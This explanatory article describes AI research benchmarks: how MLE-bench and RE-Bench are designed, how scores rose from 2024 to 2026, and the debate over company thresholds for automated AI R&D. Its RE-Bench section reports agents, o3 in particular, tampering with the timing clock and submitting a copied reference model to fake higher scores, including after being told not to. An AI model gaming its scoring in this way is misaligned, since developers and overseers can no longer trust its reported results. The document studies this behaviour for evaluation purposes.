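# Benchmarks of AI research ability: MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench

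## Why AI research ability became something to measure

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets developers compare systems with each other and over time. MLE-bench (October 2024), RE-Bench (November 2024) and PaperBench (April 2025) measure how well AI systems do the work of AI engineers and researchers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made MLE-bench and PaperBench. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, made RE-Bench.

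All three benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the results and deciding what to do next. For example, an agent asked for a sorting function writes it, runs it, finds that it crashes on an empty list and fixes it, while a chatbot only returns text. The benchmarks bear on AI research automation, meaning AI systems that do AI research and development (R&D) with little or no human help.

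### The concern

AI companies improve their models through research. People think of a change to the training process, write the code, run the experiment and keep what works. If a model can do part of this work, the company can run many copies of it at once. The improved model is also a better researcher, so the next round may go faster. In the ethics statement of *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) warn that agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models, the most capable of their time, much faster than human researchers do. They add that if innovations arrive faster than people can understand their effects, developers may build models capable of catastrophic harm before they know how to secure and control them.

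In the impact statement of *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) distinguish replicating published research from improving it. Replication shows that an agent has expertise and can work independently, but an agent that also repeatedly refines and improves the research could shorten the time between models until little is left for risk assessment or safety work. They also expect benefits from this ability, including faster AI safety research, so its effect on safety largely depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as other work.

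The size of the effect is disputed. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. But experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also notes in a footnote to its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A benchmark cannot settle the dispute, but it can measure one factor, which is how much of the labour agents can do.

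### Company thresholds, then and now

Both OpenAI papers propose their benchmarks as measures for the same three company policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In such a policy, a company describes dangerous abilities in advance and states what it will do once a model has them.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would keep developing it only if that risk was high or below. A model that could do AI research entirely on its own counted as critical, so OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the grade.

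In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version that Starace and colleagues cite, that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its research thresholds were the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and to dramatically accelerate the growth of "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework was looser. The company would draw up a response plan once a model passed its early-warning tests for machine-learning R&D, and if protections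 were not ready, it would hold back the model or add further checks.

All three companies have since rewritten these rules. OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades in April 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* places research ability under "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it sustains a pace of generational model improvement five times as fast as in 2024. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains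 the foundation of its approach.

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for "superhuman" and never defines the protections required at the Critical level. It adds that in the GPT-5.5 system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision has two levels for research. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other if it can automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

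Anthropic has the most detailed wording, in force since July 2026. Its threshold can be met in two ways:

- Its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.
- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still more acceleration.

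"Double" here means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

Anthropic has changed its planned response to crossing the threshold more than the threshold itself. It used to promise to stop, but since rewriting its policy in February 2026 it mostly promises to monitor closely and report. The rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. Its own plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. They do not include a pause, though the company says it remains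 free to pause.

Anthropic has stated that it met this threshold, though for most of 2026 it said, with growing doubt, that it had not. In February Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on automated R&D in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample. In July Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below the threshold, and in September it still considered Claude Mythos 5.1 well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

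Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought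 it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had already concluded from METR's figures that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the system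 card's verdict on similar grounds. However, the doubling is still closer to a forecast than to a measurement, because the estimate's range extends down to 1.1.

### The gap in existing tests

By 2024 the usual tests of coding skill were no longer of much use for measuring AI research ability. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions from descriptions, and Chan and colleagues note that one system, AgentCoder, had reached 96.3% on it and 91.8% on a similar test, MBPP. Yet nobody had automated the job of a software engineer. When scores are that close to the maximum, a test cannot distinguish a good system from a much better one. SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source projects, was harder, but scores on it were climbing steadily, and its tasks involve repairing software rather than training models.

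The nearest predecessor was MLAgentBench, which Huang, Vora, Liang and Leskovec published in 2024. It has 13 machine-learning tasks, some from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and some created for the benchmark. Each task comes with a simple working solution, and the main measure is how often an agent improves on it by at least 10%. For example, an agent given a classifier with 60% accuracy would succeed by reaching 66%. The benchmark is a useful first test, but it is so small that each task accounts for almost eight percentage points of the total. The agent also doesn't have to build a solution from scratch, and beating a weak baseline shows little about how it compares with a skilled person.

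The results of existing comparisons with people depended heavily on who picked the tasks. The company Weco AI reported that its agent AIDE beat more than half of the human competitors in a set of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues chose their own set of contests and found that the models available at the time of Weco's report would have beaten the median competitor only about 10% of the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

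### Four kinds of research work

"AI research" covers several jobs, and an agent may be good at one and poor at another. Four are worth keeping apart.

- Improving a given score. Someone else has fixed the task, the data and the measure, and the researcher pushes the number up. Given ten thousand labelled X-rays, for instance, the job is to raise a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 92%.
- Replicating a known result. A paper reports that a training technique halves the error rate; the researcher writes the code from the paper's description and checks whether the error really halves.
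- Choosing a question. A researcher notices that chatbots miss facts in long documents and decides to find out whether a fact's position in the text matters.
- Inventing a method. Someone thinks of switching off random parts of a neural network during training, so that the network relies less on any one of them, and shows that this works.

These kinds of work overlap, since reaching a difficult score may require a new method. Still, improving a score and replicating a result are far easier to turn into benchmarks, because the tester has the measure or the answer beforehand. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions supply a clear problem, clean data and a definite metric, whereas real AI research may begin without even a problem statement. There was less evidence in 2025 about how well models could choose a research question. Starace and colleagues cite a study in which language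 models produced research ideas as novel as those of human PhDs within specific domains, but a novel idea may not be worth pursuing.

### Terms the tests share

A model needs a scaffold to work as an agent. The scaffold is the program that prompts the model, gives it tools and organises its attempts. The same model can score very differently in two scaffolds. One may end the run as soon as the model marks the work as finished, while another keeps prompting it for a better answer until time runs out. The time budget is the working time that an agent or a person may spend on a task. Quick coding matters more with a budget of an hour than with a budget of a week, which leaves time to abandon a bad plan and start again.

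A human baseline is a set of results from people who attempted the same tasks as an AI agent. If an agent's program has a 12% error rate, that figure means little without a comparison, such as the 5% that experienced engineers achieve. The people's skill and the hours they spent matter as much as their scores.

Agents can also try a task more than once, and two measures of this are common. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts has a pass@8 of about 83% if each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance on every task, but only 20% if it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the others. Best-of-k is the highest score among k independent attempts, so runs of 61, 70 and 66 points give a best-of-3 of 70. Picking the best attempt requires a reliable way to score them all, which a benchmark provides but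 ordinary research often does not.

Contamination means that a score is inflated because the model saw the tasks or their solutions in training. In early experiments, for example, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of data from a well-known Kaggle competition about the Titanic, and it could reproduce several more. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task, as when an agent asked to speed up a program tampers with the clock that times it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning during a pre-release evaluation detected many cases of such cheating.

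## MLE-bench: Kaggle competitions as a test of machine-learning engineering

MLE-bench uses 75 past Kaggle competitions to test how well an agent can improve a given score. In a Kaggle competition, the host publishes a data set and a measure of success, and teams submit predictions for test cases whose answers the host keeps secret. Kaggle ranks the teams and awards the best ones bronze, silver or gold medals. These rankings therefore provide a human baseline, in one case from more than three thousand teams.

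### Design

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions. They left out Kaggle's "community" competitions, which go through less rigorous vetting, and screened the other 586 by hand. They kept competitions that resembled current machine-learning work and whose grading they could reproduce. The tasks include predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines break down and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

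MLE-bench also estimates how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 low-complexity competitions would take under two hours, the 38 medium ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high ones more than ten. The low-complexity group is also used alone as MLE-bench Lite, which is cheaper to run.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. For those competitions, MLE-bench splits the public training data again, usually setting aside 10% as a new test set. It grades an agent's predictions locally and finds where the score would have placed on the final human leaderboard. This comparison with people is indirect because the agent and the human teams mostly faced different test cases. The researchers checked that sample submissions scored about the same on the original and new test sets.

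An agent gets the competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). It has to write code that trains a model, then submit the model's predictions. It can check whether its file has the right format, but it never learns its test score, so it must hold back some of the training data to compare its programs. It may not look up solutions online or write down answers from memory. The team searched the agents' logs for violations and compared the submitted code with 50 public solutions for each competition.

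Kaggle's medal cut-offs depend on how many teams take part. With 1,500 teams, bronze requires a finish in the top 10% (150th place or better) and silver a finish in the top 5% (75th or better). Gold goes to the top ten plus one more team for every 500, which means down to 13th place. A real competition with 1,688 teams has the same gold cut-off, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), because the next place is added only at 2,000 teams. In small competitions, a larger share of teams wins medals. With 81 teams, the top 40% win one, down to 32nd place.

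The benchmark's main score, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal. Three runs through all 75 competitions make 225 attempts, so 45 medals would give a medal rate of 20%.

### The first results

The best results in 2024 came from AIDE, Weco AI's scaffold for Kaggle competitions. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three operations: the model drafts a new program, debugs one that crashed, or makes a single change to one that works. The programs form a tree, with each revision branching from the version it changes. AIDE mostly extends the best working program so far, and finally submits the one with the best score on the held-back data.

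OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts with AIDE, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o, 7.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It averaged seven gold medals per run through the 75 competitions, and a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. But some of the competitions never awarded medals on Kaggle, and the agents had newer technology than many of the people they were ranked against.

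Results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o scored 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds that tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE keeps prompting the model for a better score until the 24 hours are up or it has produced 500 programs.

Many attempts failed for basic reasons. Only 55% of GPT-4o's attempts with AIDE produced a valid file, compared with 83% of o1-preview's. Agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. Extra hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o's medal rate was 10.2% with two GPUs, 8.7% with one and 9.1% with none, and the team found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs it read. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate slightly, to 11.8%.

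### Several attempts at each competition

Chan and colleagues also measured pass@k, counting any medal as a success. If an agent has made n attempts at a competition and c of them won medals, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to pick k attempts from the n, and the top counts those that include no medal. The published figure is the average over all competitions.

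Suppose 2 of 16 attempts won a medal. At k = 1, 14 of the 16 possible picks have no medal, so pass@1 is 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%. At k = 8, 3,003 of the 12,870 possible groups of eight attempts contain no medal winner, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 76.7%.

With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. It would have reached 77% if every attempt at every competition had the same 16.9% chance of success. The model succeeded repeatedly in some competitions and almost never in others, so most of its failures were not due to bad luck.

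### Scores since 2024

Selected entries from the public leaderboard show the rise. The figures are medal rates in per cent, by complexity.

| Date | Scaffold | Model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
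| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |

The leaderboard's figure for o1-preview is slightly higher than the paper's 16.9%. The largest jump in scores came in late 2025, mostly on medium-complexity competitions, where agents had been winning medals in about one competition in five.

Scores kept rising in 2026. In August, *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (Fu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported 64.9% in only 12 hours per competition for Iris, a scaffold that keeps a list of claims about the task and revises them as results come in. In the same month, *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei, reported 70.2% in 24 hours with up to two GPUs, and estimated that a limit of one GPU would have cut this to 63.6%. In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% in 24 hours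 and 76.0% in 48. ScienceFlow's three runs ranged from 68.0% to 72.0%, so Pro² Agent's half-point lead over its average at 24 hours is not meaningful.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, report 80.0%, but on an easier test. Their system, PRAXIST, made many attempts at each competition, and they counted the one with the best official test score among those that passed their check for cheating. The 80.0% is therefore a best-of-k score, with the hidden answers used to pick the best attempt.

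The same study also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison, and this result is arguably more informative. Claude Code won medals in 73.3% of the competitions, even though five were left unscored after a screen for severe cheating and counted as failures. Both systems could run up to eight single-GPU experiments at once, far more than the standard test allows. The Claude Code run cost about $38,400 in model use, and the PRAXIST run cost about $3,100.

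OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 also reports MLE-bench results, but for only 30 of the 75 competitions, according to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026). Twenty-five of those 30 are of medium or high complexity, so the scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

### Better models or better scaffolds

Models and scaffolds both changed over these two years, but a few leaderboard entries share a model or a scaffold. With o1-preview, replacing AIDE with the newer R&D-Agent raised the medal rate from 17.1% to 22.4%. Replacing o1-preview with GPT-5 then raised R&D-Agent's rate to 35.1% in half the time, a gain more than twice as large as the one from the newer scaffold.

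Other entries suggest the opposite. Famou-Agent scored 43.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2025, and its second version scored 59.6% with the same model in December. But teams use different hardware and rarely make more than three runs, so none of these comparisons is a clean experiment.

Brilliantov and colleagues published a cleaner comparison in October 2026. They built Malena, a plain coding agent that works in one long session. The model can read and write files, run commands, check the remaining time and register submissions. Malena does little more than prompt it to continue when it stops. They compared Malena with four elaborate scaffolds on 30 competitions, with the same hardware and 24 hours for each. The table gives medal rates in per cent for four models, with a dash where they report no result.

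| Scaffold | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 17.8 | 44.4 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Arbor | – | 50.0 | 45.8 | 60.0 |
| AiScientist | 20.0 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 52.2 |
| MLEvolve | 22.2 | 26.7 | 39.2 | 50.0 |
| ScienceFlow | – | 34.4 | 24.4 | – |

With the two strongest models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, no scaffold beat the plain agent. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash is within the margin of error. Changing the model made a large difference even with the same scaffold. MLEvolve scored 22.2% with Gemma and 50.0% with Kimi K3.

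Their other experiments suggest why. The biggest gain came from letting the model inspect files and run code itself. In older scaffolds such as AIDE, the model only writes text, and the scaffold has to run the program and pass back the errors. Once the model could do this itself, adding search trees or teams of agents did not significantly improve results. MLEvolve also lost medals because it did not always submit its best program. If it had, it would have reached 63.3% with Kimi K3, close to Malena's 65.6% on the same terms.

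Weaker models still benefit from a scaffold. With Gemma, MLEvolve beat 43% of human entries on average and Malena beat 32%, although the difference in medals was within the margin of error. *MLExpert* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model, Nex-N2.5-mini, which scored 47.0% on MLE-bench Lite in a specialised scaffold and 36.4% in Claude Code.

Malena's designers may have tuned it better than its rivals, though they fixed bugs in the other scaffolds and tried alternative settings. ScienceFlow's results are the most puzzling, because it scored 24% to 34% here and its developers reported 70.2%. The hardware and the set of competitions differed, but 21 of the 30 competitions here were of medium complexity, where the developers had reported 74.6%. Either the system depends heavily on its exact settings or the original result is hard to reproduce.

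### Leaks, crowded leaderboards and old competitions

Every competition in MLE-bench is public, and so are many winning solutions, so contamination is a risk. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for it in two ways. First, they measured how much probability its base model assigned to the words on each competition's page and in its five most popular discussion posts, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. They found no link between this familiarity and the medal results. Then they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide their origin. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

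This is reasonable evidence that memorization did not inflate GPT-4o's score. It does not apply to 2026 models, whose training data may include MLE-bench's own code and two more years of published solutions.

Label leakage is a more definite fault. In four competitions, the files that the agent receives reveal the test answers:

- In a competition about locating smartphones, the test folder still contains the log of the reference device that recorded the true positions.
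- In one about kidney images, an extra file holds the outlines that the agent is supposed to find.
- A gesture-recognition competition includes the labels with its test videos.
- In one about predicting whether an online request for free pizza succeeds, a data field names the giver.

The highest score on the public leaderboard, 77.8% by a system called Disarray in February 2026, is flagged because the system used leaked labels in four competitions. Those competitions account for at most 5.3 percentage points, so the leaks alone cannot explain its lead over the unflagged score of 61.3%. Flagging depends on what developers disclose, and an agent may exploit a leak without its developers noticing.

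OpenAI has left the faults in place so that existing leaderboard entries stay valid, and has promised to fix them in a second version. In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues found that the faults were still in the official preparation scripts. They repaired four of their 30 competitions, three with leaks and one that lacked data needed to solve it.

Test answers can also affect a score through the developers. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers saw the test grades between rounds of work and changed their system in response, so the paper does not present its medal share as a pass@1 score.

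Even with clean data, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a submission wins a medal. In three competitions, the best human score is barely above the median.

Agents have an advantage because some of the competitions date from 2013, and an agent can now start from pretrained networks that nobody had then. But the human competitors often had weeks or months to work, and they could usually submit several times a day and see a score each time. It is hard to say how far these advantages cancel out, so a medal is a rough guide to how an agent compares with a skilled person today.

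The competitions also come with clean data and a fixed scoring metric, so an agent that won a medal in all 75 might still be unable to do the whole job of a research engineer, which is what the company thresholds concern.

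## RE-Bench: agents and human experts on the same research tasks

For RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), METR recruited human experts and gave them the same tasks, hardware and working time as the agents. MLE-bench, by contrast, compares agents with Kaggle teams who worked under different conditions. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, each of which should occupy an expert for about eight hours.

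### The tasks and their scores

METR researcher Neev Parikh explained the design in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode recorded in December 2024. The tasks fall into three groups, according to what the participant has to improve:

- Running time. Participants speed up a kernel, which is a small low-level program for a GPU, or a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further).
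- Loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors. Participants predict the best settings for a large model from experiments on much smaller ones, build a language model without using division or exponentiation, or repair a model in which the numbers representing each word have been assigned to the wrong words.
- Win rate, or how often a model's answers beat a baseline. Participants train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions, or write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

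METR banned division, which nobody would do in real research, so that the usual techniques would fail and no online tutorial would have the answer. It also wanted tasks on which a beginner could make some progress quickly and an expert would still have room to improve their result after eight hours.

In the fine-tuning task, for example, participants must make a script run faster on four H100 GPUs without changing its behaviour, according to instructions reproduced in a student project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. The raw score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds. It counts only if the trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay close to those of a reference model. Participants can check their score as they work, and their best valid score counts.

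METR then rescales the raw score s so that it can compare different tasks:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

The working program that everyone starts with scores 0, and the reference solution scores 1. The task's author writes the reference solution, often over several days, so a score of 1 is hard to reach in an eight-hour attempt. Suppose the starting program runs in 16 minutes and the reference solution in 4. Because the raw score is the logarithm of the running time, a program that runs in 8 minutes scores 0.5, and one that runs in 2 minutes scores 1.5. The first improvements are easier by design, so getting from 0 to 0.5 usually takes less skill than getting from 0.5 to 1.

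### The first comparison

METR recruited its experts from professional contacts, graduate students at leading universities and job applicants who had passed its early hiring rounds. It matched people to tasks that suited their background, and most attempted only one. They could search the web and use language models, so the human baseline includes some help from AI. The agents also had web access but hardly used it.

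Agents did better than experts at short time budgets and worse at long ones. The experts spent most of the first two hours reading and learning the task and made little progress, while an agent might have a first solution running within minutes. After that, the experts improved quickly, but the agents often got stuck, retrying a failed approach or repeatedly running out of GPU memory. At eight hours, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts.

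The one exception was the kernel task, where o1-preview wrote a faster program than any human participant. A METR researcher later wrote an even faster one by combining ideas from several solutions.

Parikh cautioned that these were not the best experts in the world. The strongest results came mostly from METR's professional contacts, some of whom had worked at leading AI companies, and METR could not recruit many such people. The agents would have ranked lower against a stronger group. But METR had put little effort into its scaffolds and expected better ones to raise the agents' scores considerably.

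### Many short attempts

The agents' results depended on how their time was divided. An eight-hour budget allows one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs, with the agent starting afresh each time. METR counted only the best score from each set of runs (best-of-k), and for every model tested, several shorter runs beat one long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs.

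METR used the same method to estimate how people would score with more than eight hours. For a 16-hour time budget, it repeatedly drew two people who had each spent eight hours on the same task, took the better score and averaged the results. If three people scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the better scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives a best-of-2 score of 0.7, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. The human figures for long budgets therefore describe several people working separately. No one worked for 16 hours, and one person who did might score higher by building on the first eight hours of work.

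With 64 hours in total, the best agents came close to what experts achieved in eight. Their scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), METR researcher Joel Becker and a colleague recall that the team had expected scores to level off soon, because the tasks seemed far beyond the models of the time. Scores did seem to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but when the team collected more data, they kept rising.

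Scores did level off within a single long attempt. Becker points out that this matters less than it seems, because a scaffold could run many short attempts in sequence and submit the best one. He argues that many benchmarks underestimate AI systems because their runs end long before they cost as much as a person would.

An average eight-hour agent run on RE-Bench used about $123 of model input and output, so the fee METR paid an expert would have covered the model costs of about fifteen runs. Hardware adds to this. At $2 an hour per GPU, an eight-hour run on four GPUs costs another $64, or $960 for fifteen runs. Repeating an experiment fifteen times therefore becomes less attractive as the experiment needs more computing power.

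Picking the best attempt is easy on RE-Bench because the agent can usually check its true score while it works. A researcher choosing between two explanations for a surprising result has no such score. An agent could write its own tests or estimate its chance of success, but it would then sometimes pick the wrong attempt. Repeated attempts also require work that is easy to restart, such as a program that the agent can reset after a failed run. A large training run that has used up the month's computing budget is not easy to restart. For research of that kind, single-attempt results are a better guide than the best of sixteen.

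### Scores since 2024

RE-Bench has no public leaderboard, but METR releases logs of its runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists the success rates in those logs for 36 models. A selection shows how they have changed:

| Model release | Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 |
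| April 2025 | o3 | 19 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 38 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 35 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 |

For these results, METR converted each run's original score to a pass or a fail. Under the rule given in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an agent passes if it reaches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task. If that average is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.5 fails, just like one that achieves nothing.

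Converting scores to pass or fail makes progress look more sudden than it was. The early agents made progress on these tasks, but most of it fell short of the pass mark and counted as zero. A model whose scores move from just below the mark to just above it can jump from 0% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6's 97% means that it nearly always matched the average expert, but doesn't show how far it exceeded that level or whether it would beat the best experts.

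The sample is also small. METR now makes six runs per task, or about 42 per model, but these runs are not independent because a model often passes or fails the same task every time. Each of the seven tasks accounts for 14 percentage points of the score. The small sample may partly explain why newer models did not always score higher, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's early results for o3 covered only five of the tasks, and a commenter on *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* warned against reading much into them for that reason.

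Even so, a rise from 1% to 97% in under a year and a half is too large to be noise. In December 2024, Parikh said he would not be very surprised if agents matched the experts over eight hours by the end of 2025, perhaps with clever scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the experts' average in most of its runs, so his guess was about right. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 brought the pass rate close to its maximum.

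### Cheating for a better score

When agents can see a score and try to raise it, they can also cheat. METR noticed this in its first runs, without looking for it. An agent asked to speed up the fine-tuning script proposed skipping the training and submitting a copy of the reference model. It also suggested changing a few weights slightly to simulate training.

The problem was more common with o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) summarises METR's pre-release tests of the model. In 5 of 24 runs on the kernel task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by making the clock record an impossibly short running time. Across all of METR's tasks, it attempted to cheat in about 1% of runs.

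The BlueDot project tested o3 on the fine-tuning script and found cheating in all ten runs. Adding a sentence to say that the agent had to train its own model and was not allowed to copy the reference made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. The student relied on GPT-5 to identify the cheating, and ten runs are too few for a precise rate. But o3 still cheated when told not to copy the reference, which suggests that it had not simply misunderstood the task.

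Best-of-k makes cheating a bigger problem, since a run with a faked score is likely to have the highest score and be picked by anyone who doesn't read the code. If 5 in 24 runs cheat successfully and the runs are independent, a group of eight has an 85% chance of containing at least one cheat. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which human reviewers then check. In the o3 evaluation, it scored successful cheats as zero.

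### From seven tasks to a time horizon

RE-Bench measures only part of the range of AI ability. GPT-4o passed none of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its own, so the benchmark cannot distinguish GPT-4o from weaker models or Claude Opus 4.6 from stronger ones. In March 2025, METR made RE-Bench part of a broader measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

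Kwa and colleagues combined the seven RE-Bench tasks with 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours, and with 66 tasks that take seconds. For most tasks, they defined length as the average time taken by people who succeeded. But RE-Bench participants had tried to get the best score they could in the time available, so METR counted each RE-Bench task as eight hours long. RE-Bench supplied about half of the tasks of eight hours or more.

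METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1, the chance is 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

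The result puts weak and strong models on one scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, used 228 tasks. In it, o3 reached about two hours, GPT-5 three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than five hours. On the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was about four months.

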